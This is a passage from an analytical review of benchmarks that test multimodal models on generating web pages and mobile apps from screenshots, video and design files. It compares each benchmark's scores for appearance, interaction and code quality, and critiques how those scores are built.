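| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.5 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 77.3 | 83.7% |
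| GPT-4o mini | 56.3 | 91.4 | 48.2 | 74.9 | 99.0% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 45.5 | 91.5 | 77.9 | 74.6 | 86.6% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 49.7 | 89.5 | 65.2 | 63.6 | 18.7% |
| NVLM-D-72B | 54.4 | 28.2 | 55.5 | 62.3 | 23.7% |

NVLM-D-72B's results support the idea behind the benchmark. Its visual perception is about as good as GPT-4o mini's, but it writes HTML badly, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this limits how well it converts screenshots to code.

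InternVL2.5-4B corrects and edits code snippets almost as well as GPT-4o mini and is better at matching pictures to code, yet only 18.7% of its pages compiled. Lin and colleagues found that small models tend to repeat themselves or stop before finishing the page, which leaves tags open. Short questions do not test the ability to sustain a long piece of code.

The conversion scores understate this failure because they evidently exclude pages that did not compile. InternVL2-2B scores 55.9 although only 4.0% of its pages compiled, which would be impossible if the rest counted as zero. The same exclusion makes it harder to interpret a small experiment in which Qwen2-VL-7B wrote its pages with Tailwind, a CSS framework. The share of pages that compiled rose from 47% to 92%, but their average quality fell from 0.718 to 0.697. Lin and colleagues found errors in the use of Tailwind, but part of the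 decline may have come from difficult pages that previously failed to compile and so were not scored.

GPT-4o was the best model at converting screenshots to code, but it was poor at matching the two. It correctly decided whether a snippet belonged to a screenshot 65.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model can write a page without being able to identify which line of someone else's code produced which part of the picture. This weakness is consistent with how little GPT-4o usually gained from revising its own pages.

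### Locating elements and building pages

*WebMMU* covers websites in English, Spanish, German and French. It contains 6,102 questions about screenshots, 1,602 requests to edit a page's code and 436 mockups (sketches or digital drafts) that a model must turn into a page. Professional annotators wrote the questions and edit requests and drew the mockups.

Some questions require the model to give the coordinates of a box around the element to click. OpenAI's o1 got 4.9% of these right in English, compared with 72.7% of the general questions about a page and 68.2% of those that needed several steps of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 2.9% of the coordinate questions right. Yet both models were among the best at turning mockups into pages, scoring above 4 out of 5 on simple designs.

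One reason may be that HTML rarely needs coordinates. The browser stacks the three cards of the Plans page, so a model only has to know their order. The scoring was also strict. Human reviewers disagreed with the automatic judge on 11% of the answers they checked, mostly because they accepted a correct description of a link's location without an exact box. So a low score on a part can reflect the form of the answer more than the skill. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, got 30.8% of the same questions right, so some models do handle the format.

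Models scored lower on complex mockups, with top scores of about 3.4. o1 handled flat layouts but misaligned nested ones, and spacing was hardest for all the strong models. These scores are somewhat uncertain because the judge's ratings of individual mockups agreed only moderately with people's. On code editing, the commercial models did only slightly better than the large open ones, and no model produced a patch file (a list of changes to a program) that worked without manual fixes. *WebMMU* does not test whether a model's scores on questions and edits predict its scores on mockups.

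### Scoring the picture and the code of one answer

*WebUIBench* and *WebMMU* give each skill its own questions. *Omni-I2C* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives one piece of generated code separate scores for its picture and its content. The published version has 1,130 samples in five languages: Python, LaTeX, HTML, SVG for vector drawings, and SMILES for molecules. The HTML items come from galleries of charts, so the benchmark contains no ordinary web pages, and its results bear on screenshot-to-code generation only indirectly.

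To stop models from relying on memory or expectation, Zhou and colleagues changed colors, positions and labels, and sometimes replaced words with nonsense. A model that guesses a label from context will then get it wrong.

For most of the languages, a multimodal judge scores the rendered picture for style, layout, elements and text. In a test with ten human raters, its rankings of three models' pictures had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ones, against 0.44 for CLIP similarity. A second model compares the code with a checklist prepared in advance:

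```
functional coverage = functions found in the code / functions on the checklist
parameter accuracy  = parameters matched exactly / parameters on the checklist
```

A bar chart's checklist might list "draws grouped bars" as a function and the height of each bar as a parameter. Here are the averages for three models, with and without an instruction to describe the image before writing any code:

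| Model | Prompt | Picture | Functions | Parameters | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | direct | 71.0 | 57.8 | 39.9 | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | direct | 62.6 | 55.8 | 40.0 | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | describe first | 70.0 | 57.0 | 39.9 | 93.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | direct | 31.8 | 26.8 | 23.1 | 72.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | describe first | 42.3 | 28.6 | 24.1 | 88.4% |

Every model Zhou and colleagues tested scored lower on parameters than on functions. They conclude that models grasp the logic of a figure better than its exact values, which would fit the trouble models have with widths and font sizes. But the scoring exaggerates the gap. In the prompt for Python, a partly correct function earns half a point, while a parameter that differs in any way earns nothing. By the same rule, a copy of the Plans page that used `480px` in place of `120%` would lose the point even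 though the card would be exactly the right width.

The separate scores are more useful for showing the effect of a prompt change. When InternVL3.5-8B described the image first, its picture score rose by 10.5 points but its parameter accuracy rose by only 1. More of its programs ran, which would account for about two-thirds of the gain in picture score if failed programs score zero. The description therefore seems to have helped the model mainly to write working code, and hardly at all to read values more exactly. With direct prompting, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B match on parameter accuracy but differ by 8 points on picture score, so neither score can substitute for the other.

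### From the whole back to the parts

Scores on individual skills separate weak models from strong ones but are much less useful for predicting which strong model will copy a page best. A good copy is even weaker evidence that a model has a particular skill. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average on Design2Code's five measures, with Claude Opus 4.6 two points behind. On altered pages from the same collection, both models missed most of the changed card widths and nearly all of the changed font sizes.

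The two results do not conflict, because one card of the wrong width barely changes a page-level score. But they leave open how often such errors occur when a model copies a whole page. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the code for the neighboring elements, whereas a model that copies a page from a screenshot writes that code itself. It has written only the Basic card when it reaches the Plus card, but it may have written dozens of items by the end of a long list, so the bias could grow stronger down the list. Measuring this would require giving models the altered screenshots without any code, having them write the whole page, and checking the one element that changed.

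## Tests of interaction, multi-page sites and code quality

Most of the tests so far score a page without interacting with it. Real pages also respond to clicks, lead to other pages and adapt to the window size, and developers have to keep changing the code. A single screenshot shows none of this, so researchers testing these qualities give the model several screenshots, a screen recording or a design file. They then click through the generated page, resize it or read its code.

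Suppose that a click on the Plus card replaces its price with the word "Selected". The model receives two screenshots, one from before the click and one from after. A correct copy needs a short script in JavaScript, the language that gives web pages their behavior:

```html
<div class="card wide" onclick="this.querySelector('p').textContent = 'Selected'">
  <h2>Plus</h2><p>$9 a month</p>
</div>
```

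Without the `onclick` part, the page looks the same until someone clicks the card. A measure that compares only screenshots taken before the click would give both versions the same score.

### One click at a time

*Interaction2Code* (Xiao, Wan and colleagues, 2024) poses this task for 374 interactions on 127 real pages. Of these pages, 100 come from C4, the source of Design2Code's pages, and 27 from popular open-source projects. The prompt requires the model to give each interactive element an id, such as `interact1`. A program finds the element by its id, operates it, takes a new screenshot and subtracts the old one to isolate the region that changed. It then compares this region with the one that changed on the original page.

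The implement rate is the share of interactions that the program could detect. It doesn't measure whether they behave correctly, which four doctoral students judged by hand. These are the results for direct prompting:

| Model | CLIP similarity, whole page | CLIP similarity, changed region | Implement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.57 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.56 | 78% |
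| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 67% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models handle the interactive part of a page worse than the page as a whole. Most of the gap seems to come from missing interactions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 79% of the interactions and averaged 0.57 on the interactive part. If missing interactions count as zero, the ones it did produce average 0.57/0.79 = 0.72, the same as its full pages.

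The students sorted the errors into ten types. Five concern the element, which can be missing, do nothing, be the wrong one, have the wrong type or sit in the wrong place. The other five concern the effect, which can appear in the wrong place, have the wrong type, change the wrong element, work only in part or do something else. For example, an effect works only in part when a user can select a button but not unselect it. This error may be partly due to the screenshots, because a picture of the selected state doesn't show what a second click should do. When an element was missing, did nothing or had the wrong function, fewer than 10% of the interactions were usable.

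Small changes were harder to place correctly, and the hardest were those that affect less than 2.5% of the screen. The new word on the Plus card would fall in this group, since it would cover well under 1% of the screenshot. Drawing red boxes around the interactive elements and their effects helped most models.

Describing the interaction in words as well as pictures also helped. On ten pages where the model had failed, GPT-4o's CLIP similarity for the changed region was 0.37 with pictures alone, 0.42 with text alone and 0.67 with both. The size of the gain is uncertain because Xiao and colleagues chose failed pages, where almost any change to the input could have raised the scores. The models are also old, and a limit of 4,096 output tokens may have cut off long pages before the scripts, which often come at the end.

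### Chains of actions

Many tasks on a website take several steps. To search, a user clicks a box, types a word and presses Enter, and each step depends on the one before. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebIGBench, which tests such sequences. The benchmark has 103 pages from popular websites and 871 actions, an average of 8.5 per page. The actions include 671 clicks, and the rest are typing, scrolling, key presses and tab switches.

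The model receives a screenshot of every state and writes one HTML file. An agent, in this case a multimodal model that operates a browser, then tries to carry out the original task on the generated page. It may take up to twice as many steps as the original needed. A second model matches the agent's actions to the original ones, which gives two measures:

```
success rate      = tasks the agent finished / all tasks
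action completion = average over tasks of (matched actions / original actions)
```

Wu and colleagues ran the test with screenshots alone and again with a written list of the actions. The similarity scores below are for screenshots alone and cover only the steps that the second model could match:

| Model | CLIP similarity | Success rate, screenshots alone | Success rate, with action list |
|---|---|---|---|
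| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 52% | 70% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.75 | 35% | 48% |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.74 | 23% | 23% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 0.73 | 28% | 47% |
| Grok-4 | 0.73 | 23% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 31% | 60% |

Wu and colleagues take the gap between the similarity and success columns as evidence that pages look right but don't work. The two scales are hard to compare, though, because CLIP similarity stays high even for very poor copies, while one broken step can make a whole task fail. If each step worked independently 93% of the time, an agent would finish about 54% of 8.5-step tasks, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's result.

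The order of the models is more informative, because it differs between similarity and success rate. GPT-5 has the lowest similarity score but the third-highest success rate, or the second-highest with the action list. GLM-4.5V is third on similarity and tied for last on success. Part of this difference is a selection effect, because a model whose pages break early gets a similarity score only for the steps before the break.

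Adding the action list nearly doubled GPT-5's success rate with the same screenshots. GPT-5 could therefore write many of these interactions once it knew what they were, but had more trouble inferring them from the screenshots alone. The list may also have helped simply by giving the model the names of the elements that the agent would later look for.

Wu and colleagues used keywords to sort 959 written explanations of what went wrong. In 45% of them, the element was missing or the agent couldn't find it, while in only 2% it was there but did nothing. The sorting agreed with human labels in 42 of 50 cases. The success rates imply only about 733 failed runs, so some of the 959 explanations must come from runs that reached the end.

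### Pages from video

Screenshots show the states before and after an action but not the movement between them. *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models a screen recording of a page, along with its images, and asked for the code. To avoid pages that models might have memorized, the researchers had a model describe real showcase videos and rewrite each description around an invented business. Five models then each built a page from the description, and the recording of the best version became the reference. The benchmark has 175 pages.

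A program records the copy while scrolling and hovering over elements. Kimi K2.5 then checks it against 32 to 248 yes-or-no criteria written for that page, and the score is the percentage met. In a comparison with human preferences, this scoring agreed 96% of the time. These are the five best models:

| Model | Overall style | Interaction and motion | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.4 | 60.1 | 79.1 |
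| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.2 | 59.1 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 89.8 | 60.0 | 77.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7 | 54.3 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 56.5 | 76.7 |

Kimi K2.5 judged its own pages, so its narrow first place means little. The gap of 27 to 33 points between style and motion is too large for that to explain, but the video input may account for some of it. Dai and colleagues gave the GPT and Claude models 32 frames from each video and the other models two frames per second. At that rate, a card that changes color in a quarter of a second can do so between two frames, and the model would have to guess at the movement. The score also measures animation better than it measures whether a page works, because the program doesn't click through a task.

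### Whole websites

He, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision2Web*, set 193 tasks at three levels:

- **Static pages (100 tasks).** The model receives screenshots of the same page on a desktop, a tablet and a phone, and writes one page that fits all three. On the Plans page, the phone screenshot would settle whether the outer box has `width` or `max-width`.
- **Interactive sites (66 tasks).** The input is about six screenshots and a description of how the pages connect.
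- **Full-stack sites (27 tasks).** The model also receives a requirements document and has to build the parts that users don't see, such as a database.

The models worked inside a coding agent, a program that lets them create files, run the site and fix errors. He et al. tried two agents, OpenHands and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Visual and functional scores come from separate tests. For the visual score, a multimodal judge compares each part of a rendered page with the screenshot. For the functional score, an agent uses the site. Each test specifies a goal, the actions to take and the result to check, so the agent can't stray from the task or set its own criteria for success. The score is the share of tests the site passes. People agreed with the agent on 87% of a sample of 250 checks.

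Here are the scores with OpenHands for the five strongest models. The other three completed almost none of the full-stack work.

| Model | Static, visual | Interactive, visual | Interactive, functional | Full-stack, visual | Full-stack, functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.8 | 29.7 | 40.7 | 11.7 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 | 66.7 | 38.4 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8 | 25.9 | 38.4 | 7.7 | 17.2 |
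| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 32.4 | 59.0 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 | 44.7 | 23.9 | 61.4 | 18.3 | 49.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro was also the visual judge, so it scored its own static pages. He and colleagues later had four judges from different companies score a newer group of models, and all four ranked them in the same order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro last. Favoritism is therefore unlikely to explain much.

On full-stack sites, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 66% of the tests on navigation, 43% of those on state (what a site has to remember, such as the contents of a cart) and 33% of those on files and media. Strong models usually built the common path through a site but left out unusual cases and specific constraints.

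Scores on Vision2Web, a test of whole websites, have risen since Z.ai's comparison, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.5. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 62.9 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters released in August 2026, and 45.0 for its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B.

The 17.9-point gain between the two Qwen models is a fair measure of progress, since both figures come from the same table. Comparisons with the scores in He and colleagues' paper are less reliable, because Qwen used GPT-5.4 as the judge and judges differ in how strictly they score. The benchmark's developers also switched functional testing to Claude Code with a browser-control tool on June 15, according to the release notes of Vision2Web (2026). The official Vision2Web leaderboard therefore lists the judge and the testing agent for each season.

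Qwen's single figure is an average of the three levels. If Qwen also averages the visual and functional scores within the upper two, as He and colleagues do, visual scores make up two-thirds of the total and functional tests only a third. A model can therefore gain several points by producing better static pages, even if its sites work no better.

### Mobile apps with many screens

*Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind WebIGBench, tests whether models can turn a folder of screenshots into an app. Its benchmark, MobileForge, contains 309 screens from 29 popular apps. The model also receives a description of how the screens connect, and writes a project in React, a framework for building pages from reusable components. The project runs in a browser at the size of a phone screen.

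For each of the 701 navigation tests, Wu and colleagues open the starting screen directly, perform one action and check where it leads. If they tested the app in one long sequence from the home screen instead, a broken menu at the third step would make every later test fail too.

For appearance, a judge ranks the six models' versions of each screen, with the original hidden among them. If the judge doesn't put the original first, the ranking is discarded and the judge tries again. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always passed this check and became the judge. GPT-5.1 passed only about 35% of the time, because it reasoned that the reference was not a real candidate and ranked it last. The visual score below runs from 0, for a model that always comes last, to 1:

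| Model | Visual score | Navigation tests passed | Lines of code | Components never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.91 | 92% | 1,441 | 19.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 89% | 668 | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 82% | 920 | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 85% | 1,290 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.19 | 62% | 1,176 | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.13 | 58% | 436 | 12.8% |

All 174 projects compiled, but the system made this easier by returning any errors to the model for repair. The 92% success rate is not directly comparable with the much lower rates on WebIGBench because each test here covers a single step. At 92% per step, a sequence of 8.5 steps would succeed about half the time.

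Wu and colleagues examined 64 failures by hand. In 48%, the button was in the right place but clicking it did nothing. In 33%, the target was missing or covered by something else. These dead buttons made up 75% of the failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, though that figure is rough because each model had only 8 to 12 failures. The Plus card without its `onclick` is an example of a dead button. The missing handler causes no compiler error and doesn't show up in a comparison of screenshots.

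### Code that others can change

The last two columns of the table above concern the code itself. A React developer would write the card on the Plans page once, as a component, and use it three times:

```
<Card name="Basic" price="$5 a month" />
<Card name="Plus"  price="$9 a month" wide />
<Card name="Pro"   price="$20 a month" />
```

If a model writes three separate copies of a card instead of reusing one component, the page looks the same, but a developer who wants larger prices has to change all three. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on appearance, wrote more than twice as much code as GPT-5 and left a fifth of its components unused. GPT-5 reused each shared component 4.2 times on average, compared with 3.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Poor reuse can also affect appearance, because models often rewrote the navigation bar for each screen, and its color and size then varied from one screen to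 the next.

These counts are indirect evidence of how easy the code is to maintain. Short code can be hard to follow, and an unused component does not harm users. A more direct test would have developers change a feature in each project and record how long it took and what broke.

*Figma2Code*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives models a picture of a design and its file from Figma, a design program. The file contains exact sizes, colors and text, so the models don't have to estimate them. Across 213 cases and ten models, the pages closely matched the designs visually but adapted poorly to other screen sizes, and the code was hard to maintain.

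Exact data may even encourage such code, because a model can simply copy fixed sizes and positions from the file.

*DesignBench* is closer to a developer's daily work because models have to write new pages, edit existing ones and repair faulty ones, including pages built with front-end frameworks. It does not test interaction, as Xiao and colleagues point out in their comparison of benchmarks, so a model could score well on all three tasks even if its buttons do nothing.

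### Does appearance predict function?

Five of these benchmarks score the same models on both appearance and function, so the two rankings can be compared. The rank correlations below are calculated from the published scores, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite rankings. They use the results for direct prompting on Interaction2Code, screenshots alone on WebIGBench and OpenHands on Vision2Web.

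| Benchmark | Appearance | Function | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVR | overall style | interaction and motion | 19 | 0.95 |
| Interaction2Code | whole-page similarity | implement rate | 6 | 0.94 |
| MobileForge | visual score | navigation tests | 6 | 0.94 |
| Vision2Web | static pages | functional tests of full-stack sites | 8 | 0.68 |
| WebIGBench | similarity of matched steps | success rate | 6 | 0.55 |

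The high correlations partly reflect the wide range of models. Style scores on WebVR range from below 35 to near 90, and the weak models are weak at everything. Among the five WebVR models with the best style scores, the correlation between style and interaction and motion is −0.10. On Vision2Web, the correlation among the five strongest models is −0.20, both with OpenHands and with Claude Code. Five models are too few to show that the true relationship is negative, but there is no sign of a strong positive one.

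MobileForge is the main exception, since its correlation is high among fairly capable models. However, both of its scores come from the same finished apps, so a blank screen lowers a model's scores for both appearance and navigation. Visual and functional scores also agree within Vision2Web's full-stack sites, where they rank the five strongest models in the same order. Only Vision2Web compares copies of static pages with a separate test of working sites, which is the comparison that matters to someone who has only a static score.

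A very low score on static pages usually suggests that a model can't build a working site, but the setup may be the cause. ByteDance's Seed 1.8 scored 1.3 on static pages with OpenHands and 18.0 with Claude Code. Even with OpenHands, its interactive sites passed 34% of the functional tests.

Among strong models, the static score was a poor predictor of which would build usable software. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on static pages, but its full-stack sites passed 23% of their functional tests, against 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 was last of the five on static pages but second on the full-stack tests, where it passed 50% when it worked in OpenHands. In Claude Code it passed only 23%, so the software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.
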